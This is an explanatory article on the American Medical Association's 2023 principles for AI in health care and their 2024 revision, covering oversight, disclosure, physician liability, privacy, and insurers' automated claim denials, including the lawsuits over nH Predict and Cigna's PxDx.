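# The American Medical Association's 2023 Principles for Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use

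## How the AMA came to write the principles, 2018 to November 2023

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest organization of physicians in the United States. In November 2023 it published its *Principles for Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use*, a statement of what it wants from the governments, software companies, hospitals and health insurers that regulate, build or use AI in medicine. The principles are a nonbinding lobbying position, meant to guide the AMA when it talks to Congress, federal agencies and industry. A year later the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a revised and longer text as formal policy. The old link to the 2023 document now leads to that later text, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, dated November 2024, so it is easy to quote one version as the other.

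### How the AMA makes policy

The AMA brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies. Their representatives sit in the House of Delegates, which under the *AMA Constitution and Bylaws* is the association's "legislative and policy-making body". *AMA House of Delegates* lists 527 seats for one year, with about half held by state and territorial societies and 204 by national specialty societies.

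The House meets each June (the Annual Meeting) and November (the Interim Meeting). Delegates, councils and the Board of Trustees send it resolutions and reports, and any AMA member may comment on these at open hearings. A small group of members, the reference committee, can then recommend that the House adopt, amend or reject each item, or refer it for further study, as the AMA explained in *Doctors' passion to reshape medicine is how AMA policy gets made* (2023).

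The House elects the Board, which governs the association and carries out its policies. Between meetings, the Board can make policy where none exists, and in urgent cases it can act as it thinks best. It must then bring its actions before the House, according to the AMA's *Developing AMA policies*. The 2023 principles followed much the same route. The Board approved them in November 2023 and asked the House to adopt them the following June.

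Since its first policy on the subject, the AMA has used "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". The term covers the same software as "artificial intelligence", but the AMA uses it to express the view that software should assist the clinician and leave the judgment with a human. Medical Xpress (2018) repeated the preference, calling "augmented" the more appropriate term for health care. The AMA also has positions on software that the term describes poorly, including autonomous AI, which makes a diagnosis without a clinician deciding, and insurers' claims software, which does not assist the treating doctor.

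### The policies of 2018 and 2019

The House adopted that first policy, numbered H-480.940, in June 2018. In the press release *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then a Board member and by 2023 the AMA's president, argued that AI together with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could do better than either alone. The policy is mostly about good design. The AMA undertook to promote tools with clinical validation, meaning evidence that they work in patient care. It wanted developers to design them around their users, especially physicians, make them transparent and reproducible, protect privacy, and address bias. The Board's background report had traced bias to trial data and insurance records, which leave out people who never reach a trial or a doctor, and said that a model trained on those records can repeat the omission without anyone intending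 it.

The 2018 policy contained little on law. In it, the AMA promised to "explore" questions of liability and to advocate for appropriate oversight. A year later, it took positions on these questions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage* noted at the time that the focus had shifted from the design of the tools to their effects on patients, physicians and costs.

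The 2019 policy (H-480.939) is based on two rules. The first is that oversight should match the risk of harm and the expected benefit. The AMA's summary, *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019), lists the factors regulators should weigh, including intended use, evidence of safety and equity, and level of automation. Under this rule, a scheduling tool needs far less scrutiny than diagnostic software.

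The other rule puts liability on whoever is "best positioned to know the AI system risks" and best positioned to avert or reduce the harm. The AMA drew specific consequences from it:

- If a hospital or insurer mandates an AI system, and the mandate prevents anyone from reducing the risk, the body that issued the mandate carries the liability.
- Developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, and carry insurance for it.
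- Nobody should pay for a system sold under a gag clause (a contract term that stops users from disclosing flaws or patient harm), and whoever imposes or enforces the clause takes on liability for any harm.

The AMA also opposed penalties for physicians who decline to use AI while the standards are unsettled. The list does not cover the most common case, in which an ordinary tool makes a suggestion and the physician decides whether to follow it. The 2019 rule does not settle whether the developer, who knows the model, or the physician, who knows the patient, is better placed to prevent a mistake in that case.

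### ChatGPT and the June 2023 resolutions

When the AMA wrote those policies, its members were thinking mainly of medical devices and diagnostic software. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, and patients could ask medical questions of a product that nobody had validated for medicine.

The House responded at its June 2023 meeting with "Assessing the Potentially Dangerous Intersection Between AI and Misinformation" (H-480.935). The delegates told the AMA to study the benefits and "unforeseen consequences" of large language models and other AI-generated medical advice, to propose state and federal regulations, and to report back in June 2024. They also voted to have the AMA work with the federal government to protect patients from false or misleading advice. In its announcement, *AMA to develop recommendations for augmented intelligence*, the AMA named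 ChatGPT and warned physicians of "added liability" if they relied on unregulated tools.

In June the delegates considered another AI resolution, on collaboration between physicians and AI companies, and referred it for study, according to the AMA's *Encouraging Collaboration Between Physicians and Industry in AI Development* (2024). In November 2023 they referred a third, on people who use chatbots to get information about health policy and scope of practice (the rules on which professions may provide which care). Physicians and other clinicians have long disputed scope of practice, so the worry about misinformation from chatbots was partly professional.

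### Insurers' algorithms

The other pressure in 2023 came from reporting on how insurers deny claims. Citing documents, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used a review process called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats the figures. At that speed, all the denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory". In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The AMA's preferred phrase, "automated decision-making systems", covers simple software rules as well as machine learning, so using it doesn't require settling that dispute.

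The second system, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. UnitedHealth and Humana used it for members of their Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the federal insurance program for older Americans. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, retells the lead plaintiff's story in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also cites a March 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, which found from internal documents that naviHealth had a target of keeping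 rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection.

In its June 2024 report to the House, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024), the American Medical Association's Board wrote that plaintiffs accuse the insurers of knowing that 90 percent of the tool's denials were faulty. The complaint against UnitedHealth makes a narrower allegation, that about 90% of denials were reversed *when patients appealed* and that only about 0.2% of patients did. The complaint against Humana contains the same two figures, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. If these figures are accurate, fewer than two in every thousand patients denied had the decision reversed. They don't show how many of the others also had a good case, since people who appeal are probably not typical. A high reversal rate is also normal in this market. Across all Medicare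 Advantage plans in 2023, Potter notes, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment) and won more than 80% of those appeals. The 90% figure, the plaintiffs' best known, is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm in particular and better evidence that many denials are overturned on appeal.

The nH Predict lawsuits also came too late to have prompted the principles. Plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth on November 14, 2023, the day the Board approved the text, and Humana on December 12, two weeks after the text's release. The drafters could have known about the earlier journalism and the July suit against Cigna. The Board cited the nH Predict suits later, when it asked the House to adopt the principles.

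All three cases were still unresolved in late 2026, and no court had decided whether the systems wrongly denied anyone care.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let the breach-of-contract claims against UnitedHealth go ahead (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, read the ruling as a sign that such suits are gaining traction. By August, UnitedHealth wanted to answer the plaintiffs' claim that members overpaid for their plans with a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages over prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that the deadline for new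 defenses passed more than a year earlier. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

In August 2025, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed fraud, breach of contract and other claims against Humana to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) set deadlines of October 15, 2026, for the plaintiffs' motion for class certification and January 13, 2027, for Humana's response.

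A federal judge in California dismissed part of the case against Cigna in March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The remaining claims are in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### The regulatory gap

The AMA saw no regulator clearly responsible for most of this software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device, and by October 2023 it had authorized 692 such products, most of them in radiology. A general chatbot falls outside the definition of a device, even when a doctor asks it for a diagnosis. In its June 2024 report, the AMA reviewed the other agencies and found that each had only partial authority. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive business practices.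 The agency that runs Medicare has some power over Medicare Advantage plans. The federal office for health information technology wrote disclosure rules for predictive tools inside electronic health records, but those rules bind the company that sells the record system and require little of the AI's developer. For insurers' use of algorithms, the Board found no statute and only limited regulation.

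In 2022 federal health officials proposed making physicians liable if they relied on a clinical algorithm that discriminated against a patient. The AMA fought the proposal. It wanted binding rules that applied mainly to developers and insurers.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, directed agencies to study the field and issue guidance but created no new statutory or regulatory requirements, so it did not close the gap either. The Board later wrote that it was pleased at the "close alignment" between the order and the AMA's principles. Its report misdates the order to December 2023, which makes the principles look like the earlier document, but the order came out two weeks before the Board's vote.

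### Drafting, release and first coverage

The Council on Legislation, one of seven AMA councils that advise the Board and the House, drafted the principles. Other AMA departments reviewed them, and staff consulted outside experts and medical specialty societies with AI expertise. The Board approved the text on November 14, 2023, seven months before the study the House had ordered was due, and called it "an initial step". The AMA released it on November 28, as Medtech Insight's *AMA Establishes Principles For 'Augmented Intelligence'* reported. The Board did not describe the drafting and consultation until June 2024, and some of the consultation may have followed the vote.

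Most of the first coverage restated the press release. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *AMA Issues New Principles for AI Development, Deployment, and Use* (2023) reprinted it almost verbatim. Medical Economics' *AMA issues principles for guiding AI development and use* (2023) put the call for government policy in its subheading, while TechTarget's *AMA Establishes New Principles for AI Development, Deployment and Use* led with equity. Neither quoted anyone outside the AMA on the principles. TechTarget cited a Stanford researcher, but from an earlier interview about her own framework for using children's data in AI research.

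Several outlets also reported seven principles, including TechTarget, Becker's Hospital Review in *AMA releases principles for AI use*, and Pennic (2023) in *AMA Issues 7 Principles for AI Development, Deployment, and Use*. The document had eight headings: oversight, when to disclose AI, what to disclose about it, generative AI, physician liability, data privacy, cybersecurity, and insurers' use of automated decisions. The miscount probably comes from the American Medical Association's press release, *AMA issues new principles for AI development, deployment & use*, which has seven labeled items. The release combines privacy with cybersecurity, gives bias its own label, and covers insurers in a separate paragraph beginning "In addition". Journalists who followed that layout put insurers last, after the list, although insurers' algorithms had been one of the year's main controversies.

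## What the 2023 principles ask for

The 2023 principles are not binding, but the AMA soon used them in its lobbying. It submitted the whole document for a Senate hearing on February 8, 2024, along with a statement in which it urged policymakers to "move swiftly" and to restrict insurers' use of automated decisions. The printed record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), therefore contains the original wording, which is no longer available at the AMA's own link.

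Legislators can also turn parts of the document into law. In the American Medical Association's *Responding to AMA Board of Trustees Report* (2024), a physician executive who reviewed the principles for the AMA pointed to a California bill, AB 3030, whose author reported drawing on principles the AMA had published. By the physician's account, the bill would require a warning on any AI-written message to a patient, even one that a doctor had reviewed and signed.

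Each of the eight parts has a few paragraphs of explanation and a list of rules. Some of the AMA's firmest positions appear only in the explanations.

### Oversight

The AMA wants the federal government to write binding national rules for AI in health care, with departments and agencies working together. It says of industry promises, "Voluntary agreements or voluntary compliance is not sufficient." It keeps its 2019 rule that oversight should match the risk, and it includes in that risk harm that falls more heavily on some groups of patients than others.

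The AMA also asks hospitals and medical practices not to use AI systems whose risks they can't manage, and to fit AI into clinicians' work without adding to it. Under the first rule, a small rural practice with no technical staff might have to turn down a tool that a teaching hospital could safely use, a consequence the AMA doesn't discuss.

Clinical decisions need "specified human intervention points". The greater the possible harm, the earlier in the patient's care a physician should apply independent judgment. If software suggests a chemotherapy dose, for example, a doctor should presumably check it before anyone prepares the drug. The AMA provides no scale for measuring potential harm, so each hospital would have to choose the intervention points itself.

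Under the principles, medical specialty societies should identify the best uses of AI in their fields and "set the standard of care for AI usage". In a malpractice case, the standard of care is what a competent physician would have done in the same situation. Radiologists' societies, for example, would help define the standard used to judge radiologists in court. The societies have the expertise to do this, but they also have an interest in how their members are judged.

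### When to disclose

The AMA wants disclosure whenever AI "directly impacts patient care, access to care, or medical decision making". It also wants the use documented in the medical record, and an additional review by a licensed clinician for any patient or caregiver who asks.

This general rule doesn't specify who must make the disclosure, and it calls for disclosure "to both physicians and/or patients", which could mean both groups or either one. A hospital that told only its doctors could argue that it had complied.

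The rules for particular situations are clearer:

- AI may not write records, messages or other content on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review.
- Health care content from generative AI must carry a notice within the content itself.
- Hospitals, practices and other organizations that have patients deal directly with AI should tell them so at the start.
- Anyone who uses algorithms in ways that affect access to care, such as an insurer deciding claims, must tell the people affected.

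The notice rule applies even to text that a physician has checked. If AI drafts a visit summary, the physician must review it, and the summary must still carry the notice. In 2024, a main complaint was that these rules were too broad.

### What to disclose

This part is mainly for developers. Before a hospital or physician buys or uses a tool, its developer should provide eleven kinds of information, which cover:

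- the product's regulatory status, purpose, instructions, intended patients and setting, and known limits and risks
- the standards and clinical guidelines behind it, and how the developer involved the people it affects
- the training data: their source, size, completeness, dates, diversity and the accuracy of their labels
- evidence that the tool works, including validation by clinical experts in the intended population, results at similar institutions, steps against bias and "hallucination" (plausible but false output), and checks for drift, a loss of accuracy over time
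- privacy and security policies, and any use of current patients' data for further training
- the makeup of the design team, its conflicts of interest, and the points at which physicians took part.

Some of this information is immediately useful to a doctor. A radiologist who learns that a developer validated a tool only in adults knows not to rely on it for a child. But few practices could judge the accuracy of data labels without a specialist's help.

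The AMA wants the law to mandate transparency "where possible". It sees the greatest need in medical devices, clinical decision support and chatbots, and less in administrative software. Until such laws exist, pressure on developers to disclose has to come from their customers. The AMA says physicians should "carefully consider" whether to use a tool if its developer withholds information about it, and warns that relying on such a tool will probably increase their own liability.

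### Generative AI

Under the 2023 principles, a practice or hospital should have policies in place before anyone uses generative AI. The policies should cover false or hard-to-verify answers, outdated training data, bias, privacy, cybersecurity, physician liability, and the lack of regulatory or clinical oversight. Staff should be trained, and physicians should use these tools only when the developer has supplied adequate information. Clinicians should also be ready to counsel patients who have asked a chatbot about their symptoms.

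Under the principles, organizations should work with their software suppliers to verify the data that feed the models. Developers should use the data and prompts they collect mainly to improve the product, not simply to raise its market value.

The principles say practice policies should prohibit "confidential, regulated, or proprietary information" in AI prompts. Patient records are confidential and regulated, so a literal reading would stop a doctor from giving a chart to an AI tool to draft an office note. Yet the AMA lists office notes among the growing uses of generative AI. It also calls for compliance with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law, and gives the example of a business associate agreement, the contract a practice signs when an outside company will handle its patients' information. Such a contract would be pointless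 if no patient information could go into the tool. The AMA probably had public chatbots in mind, but it wrote no exception for secure medical products.

### Physician liability

The AMA says it wants to keep physicians' liability for AI "limited" and in line with current malpractice law. It repeats the 2019 principle that responsibility should lie with whoever can best foresee and reduce the risk, and the rules drawn from that principle. Those rules place liability on anyone who issues a mandate that keeps others from reducing the harm, on developers of autonomous AI when it fails, and on anyone who imposes or enforces a gag clause.

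Under the 2023 addition, physicians who neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about a tool's quality and safety "should not be held liable" for its performance. This is a fairly modest addition, because a doctor who reasonably relied on a faulty device is usually not negligent under ordinary law. The gag-clause rule goes further because it covers "any harm", which could include harm that the secrecy did not cause.

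Physicians would still be liable for their own mistakes. In June 2024 the American Medical Association's Board told delegates that a doctor could face a claim for "negligent selection" of a tool, such as using software on patients for whom it was not intended or choosing a product with no evidence of clinical validation. The Board also saw no clear legal standard for how far a doctor may rely on an AI diagnosis, and it thought courts might one day consider claims against doctors who had failed to use AI.

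The physician's protection depends heavily on the phrase "reason to know", which the AMA doesn't define. A warning from a colleague would presumably count. A developer's refusal to share its validation data is a less clear case, but the AMA's warning about undisclosed tools suggests that it might count too. The physician could then lose the protection because the developer withheld the data.

### Data privacy and cybersecurity

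The principles place most of the privacy duties on the organizations that hold the data. These organizations should explain why they are using generative AI and what will happen to people's information. Individuals should have the right to opt out, to update their data, or to have a tool "forget" it, and these rights extend to training data. The right to have data forgotten is hard to honor, because deleting a record from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The AMA doesn't explain how a developer should comply.

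Under the principles, generative tools should not re-identify people from data stripped of names. The AMA considers removing names an outdated safeguard and suggests technical protections as well as legal ones. The technical protections include federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that no single patient's data can noticeably change a result. Staff should also learn about the risks of entering sensitive data into these tools and about being open with patients.

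The AMA offers thin evidence for its claim that developers train language models on data scraped from sources that include "HIPAA-covered environments". It cites a 2022 investigation by the news site The Markup, which showed that Facebook was receiving medical information from hospital websites through a tracking tool. The investigation did not show that the data had ended up in a language model.

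The AMA wants strong cybersecurity protections against malicious attacks and manipulated inputs. One danger is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. Developers and the organizations that deploy their tools should "regularly monitor for anomalies or performance deviations" by comparing outputs with normal behavior. The AMA sets no schedule for this and doesn't require anyone to share the findings with other users. If data leaks, the organization responsible should work to notify the affected individuals, regardless of any legal duty to notify their hospital. Users should learn to recognize and report suspicious outputs.

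### Payers' use of automated decisions

The AMA accepts that payers can use automated systems to speed up approvals and reduce paperwork. Its rules are mostly about denials.

Under the principles, payers should publicly report their use of these systems to set coverage limits, decide claims or design benefits. They should base the systems on accessible, evidence-based clinical guidelines instead of their proprietary criteria, and explain the systems clearly to patients and physicians. They should also disclose the training data, show that the systems don't discriminate, and cite peer-reviewed studies that check the systems' predictions against what happened to patients. Anyone affected by a decision must have access to the criteria, guidelines and results that led to it.

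Under the principles, each patient must also get an individual assessment, and staff must be able to override the software. Payers should not base decisions on algorithms developed from "similar" patients. That rule addresses the complaints about nH Predict, but it is too broad. Clinical guidelines rest on studies of similar patients, and so do the diagnostic tools that the AMA wants doctors to have. A narrower rule that barred payers from deciding a case solely by comparison with similar patients would address the complaints.

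If the insurer's system recommends denying or limiting care, at first review or on appeal, the case should automatically go to a physician. That physician must hold an unrestricted license in the state where the patient would get the care and belong to the specialty that usually manages the condition or provides the service. Before the insurer issues a denial, the patient's own doctor must have the chance to discuss the case with the reviewing physician.

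Doctors at Cigna reportedly signed denials within seconds, so human review alone would not have prevented the alleged practice. The specialty requirement and the chance to talk with the reviewer would make that pace much harder to sustain. The rules don't require the reviewer to open the patient's record, but the AMA refers readers to an earlier policy, D-480.956, that does.

Under the principles, payers should regularly audit their systems to make sure they are not increasing denials or reducing access to care. Payers should also publish approval, denial and appeal rates with patient demographics. The wording is softer for regulators, who should "consider requiring" reports on the use of these systems.

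To support its concern about bias, the AMA cites a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. At the Senate Finance Committee hearing, chairman Ron Wyden summarized the study's finding that, on average, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for the same help. The algorithm in the study selected patients for extra care management and did not decide claims. The study is good evidence that health algorithms can discriminate, but weak evidence of how often insurers' denial systems do, which is a reason to want the published rates.

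### A worked case

Suppose a hospital requires its radiologists to run every chest CT scan through a tool that marks possible tumors. The tool marks nothing on one patient's scan, and the radiologist reports the scan as clear. Nine months later, doctors find lung cancer that was visible on the original image. The patient's oncologist asks her insurer to approve radiotherapy. The insurer's system compares her with past patients and recommends a denial, and a family medicine doctor who works for the insurer signs the denial.

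The developer was supposed to give its list of disclosures to the "purchaser and/or user (physician)", so it could have given the list only to the hospital, and the radiologist may never have seen the tool's known limits. The scan report or another part of the medical record should mention the tool. Because of the "and/or" wording, it is uncertain whether anyone had to tell the patient, and the AMA doesn't say whether the hospital or the radiologist would be responsible for doing so. The patient had the right to request another clinician's review, but she would have had little reason to ask if she didn't know about the tool.

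Suppose a hospital requires its radiologists to use an AI tool, and the tool misses a tumor. Under the AMA's principles, the hospital takes all the applicable liability if its mandate prevented the radiologists from catching the tumor, for example by barring them from departing from the tool's result. If they remained free to read each scan themselves, the rule doesn't apply. The AMA doesn't say what happens if the hospital bought the tool to save time and doubled each radiologist's daily scans, leaving them free to read each scan but without time to do it carefully. This may be a common way for a mandate to cause harm.

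The developer would have to accept liability if the tool had cleared scans without a radiologist looking at them. Here the tool only assisted, so the rule on autonomous AI doesn't apply. The developer might still be responsible under the general principle if it knew that the tool missed this kind of tumor and didn't disclose this. If the developer had also used a gag clause to stop other hospitals from reporting missed tumors, it would take on liability for the harm.

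Under the principles, the radiologist is not liable for the tool's performance if there was no reason to doubt it. That protection would be lost if the hospital's monitoring had already found missed tumors and the radiologist had heard about them. In either case, the patient could still sue over the radiologist's own reading of the scan, arguing that a competent colleague would have seen the tumor. The AMA doesn't explain how to divide the blame between a radiologist who should have looked harder and a developer whose tool should have worked better. A court would decide that under state law, and it could ignore the principles.

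The insurer has broken several of the AMA's principles. It relied on a comparison with similar patients and used a reviewer from the wrong specialty. Under the principles, it also had to tell the patient and her oncologist about the system, give them the criteria and the results, and let the oncologist speak to the reviewer before the denial.

The principles don't make clear who is liable if the delay lets the cancer spread. The payer rules contain no liability clause, and the rule on mandates doesn't apply because the insurer didn't require anyone else to use its software. The patient's lawyers could use the general principle to argue that the insurer was best placed to prevent the harm. The AMA also sets no deadline for the physician's review and doesn't require the insurer to pay for treatment during an appeal. A patient with lung cancer may not have time to wait.

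## Disputes over disclosure and liability, and the revised policy of 2024

Some of the most detailed criticism of the 2023 principles came from inside the AMA. Before the House of Delegates considered the text in June 2024, the AMA's Integrated Physician Practice Section, a group for doctors in large medical groups and health systems, had 17 physician executives with expertise in AI review it. Some of them oversaw the use of AI in their own organizations. The reviewers found the principles "reasoned and substantive" but not specific enough, especially on disclosure. Health systems like theirs would have to do much of the disclosing, so they also had an interest in narrower rules.

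### The Practice Section's objections

The reviewers had trouble applying some of the rules because the AMA hadn't sorted AI into types. One pointed to three categories that another AMA advisory group recognizes. Assistive AI helps with tasks such as scheduling, augmentative AI helps a clinician make decisions, and autonomous AI does clinical work by itself. Without categories like these, a clinic can't easily tell whether a rule meant for diagnostic software also covers its appointment chatbot.

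Another reviewer raised the example of "if-then" alerts in an electronic record, such as a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. Such an alert might count as AI under a strict definition, since a machine is doing what a person used to do. But it behaves the same way every time, and the reviewer thought organizations should spend little effort monitoring it.

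The main argument was that AI is a tool like any other. Physicians don't document every instrument or program they use in a procedure, and as AI spreads, disclosing each use could become overwhelming and slow the adoption of useful products. The reviewers compared AI with lab tests. A doctor who orders a blood test usually tells the patient what it is for, but not how often it catches a disease or correctly clears a healthy person, which the patient trusts the doctor to know.

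The comparison works best for tools with well-established accuracy. A doctor can look up the error rates of a common blood test but in 2024 often couldn't do so for an AI product, which is why the AMA also wanted developers to disclose their validation data.

The reviewers also saw a contradiction in the principles. The AMA wanted transparency rules to suit the people who use them, but the reviewers said it also wanted AI documented and disclosed at every step of treatment. Their description overstates the 2023 rule, which applied only where AI "directly impacts" care, access or decisions, though a cautious hospital lawyer could read "directly impacts patient care" to cover almost anything in a clinic.

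The reviewers proposed scaling disclosure to clinical significance. Patients would get specific information when AI contributed to a diagnosis or a treatment decision. A general notice, like the privacy forms that clinics already hand out, would cover scheduling, record retrieval and other office work. The reviewers conceded that even this approach might burden health systems more than current practice did.

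The line between clinical and office work is also less clear than the 2023 Principles suggested. Software that retrieves a patient's record is doing office work, but it can change the patient's treatment if it misses an allergy.

The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, took a milder position on disclosure than the AMA. Its policy appeared in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), four days before the AMA's June meeting. The College wanted patients and clinicians to know, "when possible", that AI was probably being used in treatment and decisions. A general notice could satisfy that, whereas the AMA's rule applied to each use.

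### California's AB 3030

One of the Practice Section's reviewers cited California's AB 3030, the bill on AI-written messages to patients, as a sign that the details of the principles already mattered. The reviewer said the bill's author had drawn on AMA principles, but the Practice Section offered no other evidence of the AMA's influence. The bill as the reviewer described it does resemble the 2023 notice rule, since neither made an exception for text that a physician had checked.

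The reviewer was describing a bill still before the legislature. The law California enacted later that year does make the exception. It requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to put a disclaimer on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, and to tell the patient how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

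When a patient asks her clinic about a test result, an answer written by software needs a disclaimer unless her doctor reads it before sending it. This gives clinics a good reason to have someone check the messages, although a doctor with a full inbox may not check them carefully.

### The House sends the report back

In June 2024 the Board asked the House to adopt the principles as formal policy. The Practice Section's leaders proposed that their delegates try to have the whole report, or at least the parts on oversight and disclosure, sent back for more work.

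According to the American Medical Association's *Report of Reference Committee B* (2024), testimony on the Board's report was mixed. Speakers praised the Board's analysis but worried that the disclosure rules would burden physicians, and they noted that the Board had left out AI's effects on scientific publishing. The House sent the report back, along with two related resolutions, for a new report in November. One resolution dealt with insurers' use of AI, and the other, from Texas, would have rewritten the AMA's AI policy more broadly.

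According to the medical news site MDedge, Christopher Libby, an emergency physician and informatics specialist in Los Angeles, asked during the debate how many delegates could identify the algorithms in their own electronic records. This objection is more serious than a complaint about paperwork, because doctors can't disclose software they don't know is there. Libby wanted the AMA to demand more transparency from the companies that sell it.

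Steven Kroft, the editor of a pathology journal, warned that language models make fake papers easier to write and harder for editors to detect. He said such papers become part of the evidence that doctors use to treat patients.

### The AMA's reply

The Board presented a longer report in November. In it, the American Medical Association defined disclosure as telling physicians or patients about AI that directly affects medical decisions and treatment recommendations "at the point of care". This definition leaves out most scheduling and billing software. The AMA also accepted that telling patients about AI built into electronic records may be less feasible, since physicians often don't know about it themselves.

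Critics had compared the disclosure rules to informed consent, the process in which a patient agrees to a treatment after learning about its risks. The AMA replied that the two are different. Informed consent can involve long forms, legal language and delays, while disclosure can be as short as a doctor saying, "I used a program to help read your scan."

This is a good answer to the complaint about paperwork, but it also shows how little the rule gives patients. A patient who is only told about the AI, rather than asked to consent to it, has no right under the policy to be treated without it, though she can ask for another review by a licensed clinician.

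Some critics feared that disclosure would damage patients' trust in their doctors. The AMA pointed to its code of ethics, under which physicians should tell patients about tools that influence their treatment. It also cited a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI. The survey supports both sides, because people who dislike the practice would presumably want to know about it, but some may trust their doctor less once they know.

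### Who should be liable

The AMA also defended disclosure as protection for doctors. If the medical record shows what the software recommended, a court can more easily separate the software's error from the doctor's. In the November report, the AMA warned that doctors will probably have a weaker malpractice defense if they say they didn't know about or understand a system.

That warning is in tension with the AMA's rule that physicians shouldn't be liable if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about a tool. The two are compatible if the rule excuses only ignorance of a hidden defect, and so wouldn't protect a doctor who never learned what the tool was for.

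A similar question lay behind the AMA's fight against the 2022 federal proposal on physicians' liability for discriminatory algorithms. Officials made the proposal under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The AMA's Board told delegates in June 2024 that the government had yet to finalize the rule, although the government had published the final version in May.

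The final rule bans discrimination through clinical algorithms and requires physicians, hospitals and others to make "reasonable efforts" to identify it and reduce the harm. The AMA supported the ban but still opposed any new liability for physicians.

Suppose a clinic uses a formula that adjusts a kidney test for race and therefore refers some Black patients to a specialist too late. As the AMA read the proposed rule, a doctor could have been liable simply for relying on the result. The final rule gives the doctor a defense if she made a reasonable effort to find such adjustments and deal with them.

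The federal rule is closer to the AMA's own position than the AMA's opposition suggests, but it requires physicians to look for problems, whereas the AMA's rule protects a physician who has no reason to suspect any. A large hospital can assign staff to look for them, but a doctor in a small practice may have only the developer's word. The federal duty is therefore much easier to meet if developers have to disclose how their tools work.

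The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors, also emphasized the physician's responsibility. Under guidance it adopted in April 2024, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations. State boards have no power over software companies, so it makes sense that the federation concentrated on doctors. The guidance doesn't settle who should pay a patient's damages. A board could discipline a doctor for following an obviously wrong dose recommendation, and a court could still make the developer pay part of the damages.

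The best argument for moving liability toward developers and hospitals is that they have more control than doctors do. A developer can retrain a faulty model, and a hospital can compare results across thousands of patients, while one doctor may see too few errors to notice a pattern. Many doctors are also employees, and the AMA noted that they may have no choice about using a system their hospital has adopted. Daneshvar and colleagues likewise wanted developers to be accountable for how their models perform.

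One argument for holding physicians liable is that they are often the only people who can compare the software's answer with the patient in the room, and a doctor who faces no liability has less reason to do so carefully. The AMA accepted part of this argument and said that physicians are ultimately responsible for choosing and using their tools appropriately.

The resolution that Texas brought to the American Medical Association's House of Delegates contained two positions on liability. In the introduction, the Texas delegation wanted liability to fall on software developers, not on physicians, who have no control over the software. In the sixth principle, the delegation divided responsibility among developers, distributors and users according to their roles. The second position is easier to defend, but it leaves a court to work out each party's share. The AMA addressed the problem again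 in a 2026 liability framework.

### What changed between June and November

The House adopted the revised policy on November 12, 2024, except for one item. The main differences from the June text are as follows.

| Subject | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | "Specified human intervention points" | Review by a "qualified human", defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI |
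| When to disclose | When AI directly affects patient care, access to care or medical decisions | When AI affects access to care, or medical decisions at the point of care, with more disclosure where the risk is higher |
| Labels on content | All health care content from generative AI | Content for patients from any kind of AI |
| Confidential prompts | Practices should ban them | No ban in the adopted text |
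| Personal data | A right to have generative tools "forget" it | A right to request its deletion |
| Physician liability | Protection for those with no reason to know of concerns | The same, plus a link to the AMA's malpractice reform policies |
| Misinformation | No separate part | A new part with six rules |
| Payers | Seven rules | The same seven rules |

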